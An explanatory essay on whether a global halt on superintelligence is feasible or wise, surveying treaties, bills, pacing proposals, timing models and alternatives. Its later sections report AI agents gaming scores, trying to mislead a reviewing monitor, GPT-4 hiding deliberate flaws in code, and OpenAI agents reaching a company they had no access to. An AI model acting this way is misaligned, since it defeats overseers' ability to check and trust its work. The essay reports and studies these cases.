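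Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics because it assumes that disagreement comes from a lack of information. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international body that exposes their research and limits the Party.

The scores above suggest how informed leaders could disagree. Suppose two leaders both put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%, the median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. A leader who scores extinction at −20 would refrain from building if the rival did too, but one who scores it at 0 would build. More briefings might not resolve this disagreement, because neither leader has misunderstood the evidence. Two leaders who preferred restraint would still need to know this about each other. Understanding would therefore help most if both governments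 reached it at about the same time and each could see that the other had.

### What did earlier agreements achieve?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites arms control to show that a treaty on AI would have some precedent, but says this doesn't make one easy. He also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Campaigners often make a stronger claim, that arms control proves rivals can cooperate.

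| Technology | Main agreement | Result | Military value | Danger to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968, and American–Soviet limits | Nine nuclear states; far fewer warheads than in the 1980s | Very high | Mainly retaliation |
| Chemical weapons | Ban, 1993 | Declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; Syria used the weapons after joining | Limited against protected troops | Moderate |
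| Biological weapons | Ban, 1972, without inspectors | Few known programmes; a huge secret Soviet one | Uncertain | High if the disease spreads |
| CFCs | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Almost complete phase-out | None | Damage shared by everyone |

Governments have been most willing to give up weapons when they had little to lose by it. The great powers agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, which were of limited use against well-equipped armies, but kept their nuclear weapons. If leaders expect superintelligence to bring military dominance, nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and a discouraging one. Nine countries have built them, and MIRI thinks an agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent even one from being built.

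Miotti is more hopeful. In Persuasion, he writes that people once dismissed nuclear nonproliferation as unrealistic too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that record began more than twenty years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it shows only that countries with nuclear weapons have not used them. If nobody could control a superintelligence, as Miotti believes, a country could not safely own one and decline to use it.

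CFCs are a better precedent if leaders believe the first table, since the countries that made CFCs also suffered the damage. Governments also acted quickly, signing the protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. However, scientists could measure the hole, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Someone who wants superintelligence to cure diseases may not regard narrower AI tools as a full substitute.

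The money at stake is also much larger. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, but this exaggerates the gap because it compares a year's sales with the value of a whole company. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, or thirteen times the CFC market before adjusting for inflation. Scher also notes that private companies develop AI, and that the same improvements make it both more useful and more dangerous. But he thinks superintelligence should be easier to give up than a weapon because it endangers its owner, though this would persuade only leaders who believe in the danger.

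More than 98% of countries could ratify a ban on superintelligence without the United States or China, since those two make up only about 1% of the world's countries. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker recommended earlier international agreements that had reached that level of ratification. The speaker also recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Legislators can evidently set a limit before a technology reaches it, but it probably helped in that case that no country expected to gain power over its rivals by exceeding the limit.

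### Bills in London and Washington

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would oblige the government to seek a global ban. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Bills from individual members rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers will not support this one but are "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

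ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power to defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system would face up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The draft also covers much weaker systems. Letting AI carry out a substantial part of AI research would be a crime with the same penalties, unless a person had approved the aims and methods before each important stage. *A Narrow Path* proposes a stricter rule, which would forbid AI from playing a major role even under supervision. In a prosecution for recklessness under the draft, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer had materially improved an AI's ability to break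 into computers on its own. That presumption could alarm companies that sell AI agents for testing their customers' security.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

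The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed the ban while preparing the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

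The Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled. Republicans then lost ground in the November midterm elections, but Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The public may be more willing, since 64% of Americans favoured a conditional ban in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Legislators would also want to know how many of those supporters would still favour a ban if they thought China might go ahead, and how many would change their vote over the issue.

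### Is pacing enough?

The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace instead of a ban. In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

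Delaying superintelligence lowers the risk of extinction if researchers use the extra time well, so Miotti overstates his case when he objects that slowing down alone would do nothing about the threat. ControlAI's own plan relies on twenty years of research. His objection is stronger if he means that a slower race can still end in superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, because a limit on speed doesn't specify what developers must know before they go further.

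Some of these executives had already offered to slow down if others did too. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Amodei said something similar in February about slowing down. These offers are consistent with preferring restraint but fearing to be alone in it. They are also easy to make while nobody can arrange for everyone to slow down. Letting outside evaluators in would be a better test of whether the executives mean it, because it would give rivals evidence of what a company was doing.

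Trump has chosen to let companies supervise themselves. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet all of its terms without slowing its AI development.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Many other governments want more than this. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its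 market. A country without a leading AI company could do that on its own, though it would have little influence if its market were small.

Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Trump administration calls all AI superintelligence, so the American name is not evidence that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence as MIRI or ControlAI define it.

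On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Bessent said afterwards. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails, which would need confirmation from either government.

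On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi sounds more cooperative, but his idea of cooperation includes spreading open-source AI to developing countries. The Daily Jagran reports that he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. MIRI's draft would ban the training of new open models above its compute limit, so China would have to give up part of its diplomacy to accept it.

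None of these commitments limits what a company may train. Under the path MIRI sketches, the two governments would soon notify each other of large training runs. This would require them to give up much less than a halt would, and it would show whether either was willing to share information its rival wanted. The two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

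## Could the restrictions do more harm than they prevent?

Even an agreement that the United States and China both wanted could do more harm than good to the people living under it. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft gives up useful AI capabilities and opens some paths to authoritarian rule. Critics press both points. Three philosophers have also argued that safety work can make an eventual disaster worse.

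### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

To enforce a halt, a government would need to know where the AI chips are, what people run on them and what the leading researchers are working on. If one of those researchers also campaigned against the government, an official could accuse her of forbidden research, seize her computers and question her colleagues. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the suspicion was genuine, because the evidence would probably be secret.

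The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to Plan A on these grounds, in remarks that thezvi quotes. He accepts that the plan is well-intentioned, but he thinks its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". He prefers outside audits, with power spread among companies and governments.

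thezvi replies that democracies already accept comparable intrusions, such as income tax reporting, drug laws, wartime controls and the Covid lockdowns, without becoming dictatorships. But the lockdowns and wartime controls ended within a few years, and a halt could last for decades. Nuclear secrecy is a closer match, since it has lasted eighty years in a country that remained a democracy.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) described the general form of this trade-off between survival and surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal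 object and a battery. Banning the knowledge would fail because other physicists would rediscover it, and a few willing people would be enough to destroy cities.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable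 to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough, so he considers much stronger policing and global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He also warns that despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country could show a better way. He gives no overall verdict, and claims only that the hypothesis is a reason to build such powers, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

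As long as building superintelligence takes thousands of specialised chips, a ban would need much less surveillance than this. If better algorithms ever let someone build superintelligence on a home computer, it would resemble the easily made bomb, and only something close to the Panopticon would stop everyone from building it. Even before then, a government that already had inspectors could easily give them more powers.

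Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would stop them from keeping that power permanently. A halt would give people time to build institutions that could prevent this. They suggest limiting abuse in the meantime through narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency.

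Their reply assumes that someone will otherwise build superintelligence, that its builders will be able to control it, and that no rival will have an equal system to check them. MIRI doubts the second assumption and expects the builders to lose control. Together, the two positions form a dilemma in which superintelligence leads to extinction if alignment fails and to rule by a few if it succeeds. A reader who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology expects neither outcome, and would see the inspectors as a burden with little benefit. The reply also assumes that governments would use the time to spread power more widely, when they could instead use it to watch their citizens with existing AI.

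Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that critics of Plan A overlook how much a superintelligence would concentrate power, though he is very unsure whether one is coming. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he says that an off-switch for everyone's computing gives its holder less power than one that lets the holder cut off opponents and carry on. He also suggests that the two sides agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%, since people who don't expect those events would lose little by agreeing. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because people have often rushed past warning signs that once seemed obvious.

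### What would delay cost?

If restrictions delay superintelligence, people will die waiting for cures it might have found. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins his argument with the 170,000 people who die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison leaves out consent. Patients choose to have surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it.

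His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never building it, and counts only the interests of people already alive. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

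Even MIRI would eventually build superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying. The best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

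Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. After that, another year of research would take away more expected years of life than it added. If the risk starts at 10%, it is already below 19%, so the formula implies launching immediately.

The answer changes if future generations count. Humanity survives the deaths of individuals, so the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the right time to launch is when another year of safety progress would only just offset that risk. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure) and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 0.9%. The table applies both rules.

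| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait if future generations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | 10 years |
| 10% | 10% | None | 22 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 8 years |

When research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, people alive today should accept even a 50% risk immediately, because most of them would die before the research helped. Their descendants would want them to wait 170 years. If the risk starts at 95%, within the range MIRI's leaders believe, the formula for people alive today gives waits of about 31, 15 and 5 years for the three rates of progress.

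Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a constant death rate of one in forty, which would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual rate is only about 0.75%, or 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most people alive today are far from old. At that rate, people facing a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait four or five years, although the best wait in the table is zero.

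If Bostrom assumes instead that people discount the future by 3% a year, the nine-year wait becomes about eleven. People who would refuse a coin toss between death and twice as many years of life should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

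A medical breakthrough would make waiting much less deadly. He calculates that if ageing killed people at a tenth of the present rate, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. This favours plans that forbid superintelligence but allow medical AI, because drugs discovered with narrower tools could reduce deaths during the ban.

The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a working AGI, because they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's halt, and it assumes people can confine the system while they study it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If governments exempted national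 security, AI work might move into military projects with less public oversight. A tightly enforced global ban might become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The paper therefore cannot settle whether to halt, because the best timing can differ by decades depending on whether future people are also counted.

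Even people who care about future generations, however, have a strong reason to keep a halt short if enforcing it carries a small yearly chance of irreversible tyranny. Suppose that enforcement raised the yearly danger of extinction, or of a permanent tyranny about as bad, from 0.1% to 1%. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would then shrink from 22 years to about 16 months.

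### Can safety work make the disaster worse?

Binder points out that selfish developers, who value only their own survival, should accept larger risks than would be good for humanity. A new safety technique might make a launch look just safe enough to tempt them, so spreading such techniques might not always reduce the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument against safety measures in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*

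They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
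2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible result. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time. The argument fits training language models on human judgements better, since the sales this training made possible helped companies pay for stronger models.

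An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment at some point. Near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, which causing harm does not. And if people use AI to defend themselves against AI, its power to harm will sometimes exceed its power to protect, even if the two are equal on average.

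Another response is to reject the second premise by arguing that governments can reduce the harm a disaster causes. They could, for example, prepare antiviral drugs or design systems that limit the damage one AI can do. Cappelen and colleagues agree that some of these measures are worthwhile. They compare the best ones to handles fixed in the rock, which make a climber less likely to fall and give a falling climber something to grab. But they expect the same three difficulties to limit such measures, and no measure can undo the deaths a disaster has caused.

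The last reply to the argument is to consider what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but they should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a challenge to the third premise, but it works better against the second, because saving the village makes the first disaster worse but the overall outcome better. They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters are coming, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They admit that such cases are complicated.

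Much therefore depends on whether an early disaster would stop AI development. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI soon kills a million people. With the measure, there is only a 10% chance of any disaster, but that disaster would kill all 8.3 billion. The expected toll is 1 million deaths without the measure and 830 million with it, so the argument can work even if the measure is not certain to fail. But this assumes that the early disaster ends the danger. If companies resume work and later cause extinction because they lack the safety measure, withholding it leads to billions of deaths. Cappelen and colleagues mention that an early failure might be too mild to stop development. They think it somewhat naive to expect a worse one to stop it, but admit that they have no decisive reply.

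The argument made by Cappelen and colleagues counts mainly against safety work that lets AI keep growing more powerful, which could include the audits in a conditional treaty and the alignment research in Plan A. A halt would instead keep AI at a level where failures do less damage. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support. The argument would count against a halt only if AI was likely to be more dangerous when the halt ended than it would have been without one, for instance because countries had accumulated chips during the halt.

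## Could humanity survive without a global agreement?

The harm done by a halt is easier to accept if every other course is more dangerous. If humanity could also survive without an agreement, supporters of one can no longer call it necessary and have to show that it is better than the alternatives. But an alternative widens the path to survival only if its own conditions are easier to meet. Some people who take the danger seriously think they are. They say humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grows, whereas a new company is sure to fail if its founder does nothing and succeeds only if the founder gets several hard things right.

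### The four courses MIRI compared

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses that the world might take. Both work at MIRI.

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
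- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government interference, much as they do now.
- Threat of Sabotage: rivals keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack it, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

They rate each course on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
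|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt mainly because it would prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to control it. They also expect companies to release powerful models that terrorists could download under the Light-Touch course. Sabotage works only if security at AI projects is tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough for rival states to see inside and do damage. MIRI's *Summary* warns that even then, countries that had given up on military dominance might build dangerous AI for economic reasons.

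The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to describe a halt that works. The two researchers list the difficulty of arranging a halt as a drawback, but that difficulty doesn't affect the rating for loss of control. If governments tried to agree on a halt and failed, the world would be back on one of the other courses. The table therefore gives good reason to prefer a halt that countries would keep, but it is much less help for choosing between a small chance of a halt and a better chance of making another course safer.

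One proposal is to build an off switch for AI development before governments agree that a halt is needed. The monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism. But a global off switch would still need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, so governments would have to agree on inspections first and could postpone only the argument about when to use the switch.

### Could the leader spend its lead on safety?

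A single company or government could decide to pause its AI development without waiting for a treaty. A company that is six months ahead of its rivals, for example, can stop for almost six months and still be first. Under this plan, which resembles the AI Futures Project's Plan C, the company would stop once its AI was good enough to do safety research, use that AI to work on alignment, and go further only when its staff believed they could do so safely.

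The nonprofit Redwood Research has studied how a developer could get useful work from an AI it doesn't trust, an approach it calls AI control. In a 2023 experiment, its researchers had GPT-4 solve programming problems while trying to hide deliberate flaws in the code. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed would not work against them, helped catch the flaws, as did people, who could check only a small part of the code. The best combinations of these checks did much better than simple safeguards.

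AI control can work without anyone knowing an AI's goals, which is a great advantage while nobody can verify them. But whoever checks the AI's work must understand it. A programmer can inspect a suspicious function in a short program, but may not recognise a subtle flaw in a proposal for aligning superintelligence.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt has planned for several levels of political will, from a strong international agreement down to a company where only a few employees take the danger seriously. Less political will means less time, and the safety staff have to choose measures undemanding enough for a company in a race to accept.

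The plan's main weakness is that a lead of about six months is much shorter than the year or more that alignment may need. The leader would also need to know how far ahead it was, but MIRI points out that capability tests are unreliable even on a country's own models. And if a spy copied the leader's model, the lead would disappear immediately.

Even a company that succeeded would have made only its own AI safe. It could publish its methods and hope that the company in second place used them, but a competitor might not if they made AI slower or more expensive. The leader could instead use its AI to stop everyone else, which is roughly what the US National Project would do.

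Barnett and Scher list seven things a national project would have to do: keep its lead, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its advantage into a decisive one, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If it had a 90% chance of managing each, given that it had managed the others, it would manage all seven about 48% of the time. Some failures would be survivable. A project that ran into a technical limit would waste money without killing anyone, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including Americans.

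Using a lead in AI development for safety research removes the need for a global agreement, the hardest political condition, but adds several other conditions. The leader has to be far enough ahead, careful enough to stop development, and secure enough to prevent its models from being stolen, and the safety research has to succeed within months.

### Can AI systems do the alignment research?

If a lead lasts only a few months, people will need AI to do much of the research. Anthropic has begun to test whether AI can do this. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

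A broader study followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, helping with harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program tested the result.

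A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

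Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The best automated method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over all their proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

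Anthropic says the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues found that the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Their check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

One experiment came closer to what a developer would need, a way for a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. To reach superintelligence this way, developers would need a long chain of such steps, and a hidden fault could pass from one model to the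 next.

Chen and colleagues found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. None of the reported results came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to align a superintelligence would have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses, and therefore too dangerous to trust with the job. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects MIRI's near-certainty. In its view, alignment research needs agents that developers could trust with machine-learning projects that would take a person a year, not superhuman genius.

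The August study partly supports that reply, because the agents made progress by patiently trying and improving known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. But every behaviour in the study had a test for whether a method worked, and no such test can settle MIRI's worry that an AI may behave well only because it is being tested. Automated researchers also can't correct faults that audits miss. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

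Alignment research could also fall behind. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such faults, perhaps slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. Relying on many AIs at once may add another problem, since Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

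This route therefore also has demanding conditions. AIs must become good at alignment research before they become dangerous, people must be able to check that research even though no test for it exists, and companies must wait for the answer.

### What if AI remains a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any of this will be necessary. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people remained in charge. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

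"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is often the slowest step. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. More recently, hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that had looked good during development but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make people cautious about using AI where mistakes can kill.

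Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI capable of running an electricity grid would control it only if somebody connected it. They expect organisations to demand reliable work on minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures that nobody can predict. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a thief, so they would rely more on email filters and better bank security than on the AI refusing. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and that if everyone depended on a handful of models, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

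The main weakness of this argument is that an intelligence explosion could begin inside an AI company, whose engineers adopt new models immediately, even if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to that company. But the attack was not a catastrophe, which fits the view that society can absorb serious failures. Barnett and Scher object that resilience will not be enough against biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

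Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in September 2025. They said that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable, and they doubted there was much middle ground between their view and the expectation of superintelligence. Two months later, they published a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Larsen and others that showed more agreement than this suggested. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

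Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and when. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, humanity needs competent regulators and decent security, but its survival does not depend on any single measure succeeding. This is the only route considered here that would not be narrow. If they are wrong, it would give little protection, because defences such as better email filters would not stop a superintelligence. A government that is unsure could still start with measures that are useful in both cases, such as audits and reports on what companies are building.

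### Plans that don't wait for the world to agree

Nathan Helm-Burger, who has developed tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, published his own plan in 2024. He also believes the path to survival is narrow, but he thinks a pause in large training runs would backfire. Researchers who could no longer train bigger models would look for better algorithms, and the first large run after the pause might produce a far more capable AI.

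He would have the American government nationalise the leading AI laboratories. He expects bureaucracy to slow the work and secrecy to keep discoveries from spreading, which might gain two or three years. In that time, people would use AI only as an obedient tool. He doesn't think this can last, because powerful agents will become easier to build. His long-term answer is to create digital people, conscious software minds with human values. They could improve themselves as fast as any rogue AI and would have a head start on it.

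This plan arguably requires more than MIRI's. Countries would have to open their biology laboratories and data centres to inspection, and the president would have to resist abusing the world's most powerful AI. The digital people would have to keep their human values while redesigning their own minds. The delay may also be too short. Helm-Burger thought that dangerous AI might arrive within five years, so a three-year delay would last until about 2032. He expected the first complete scan of a human brain only by the mid-2030s, and a working digital copy a couple of years later. Researchers might create digital people sooner without copying a brain, but he concedes that nobody has a test for whether a machine is conscious.

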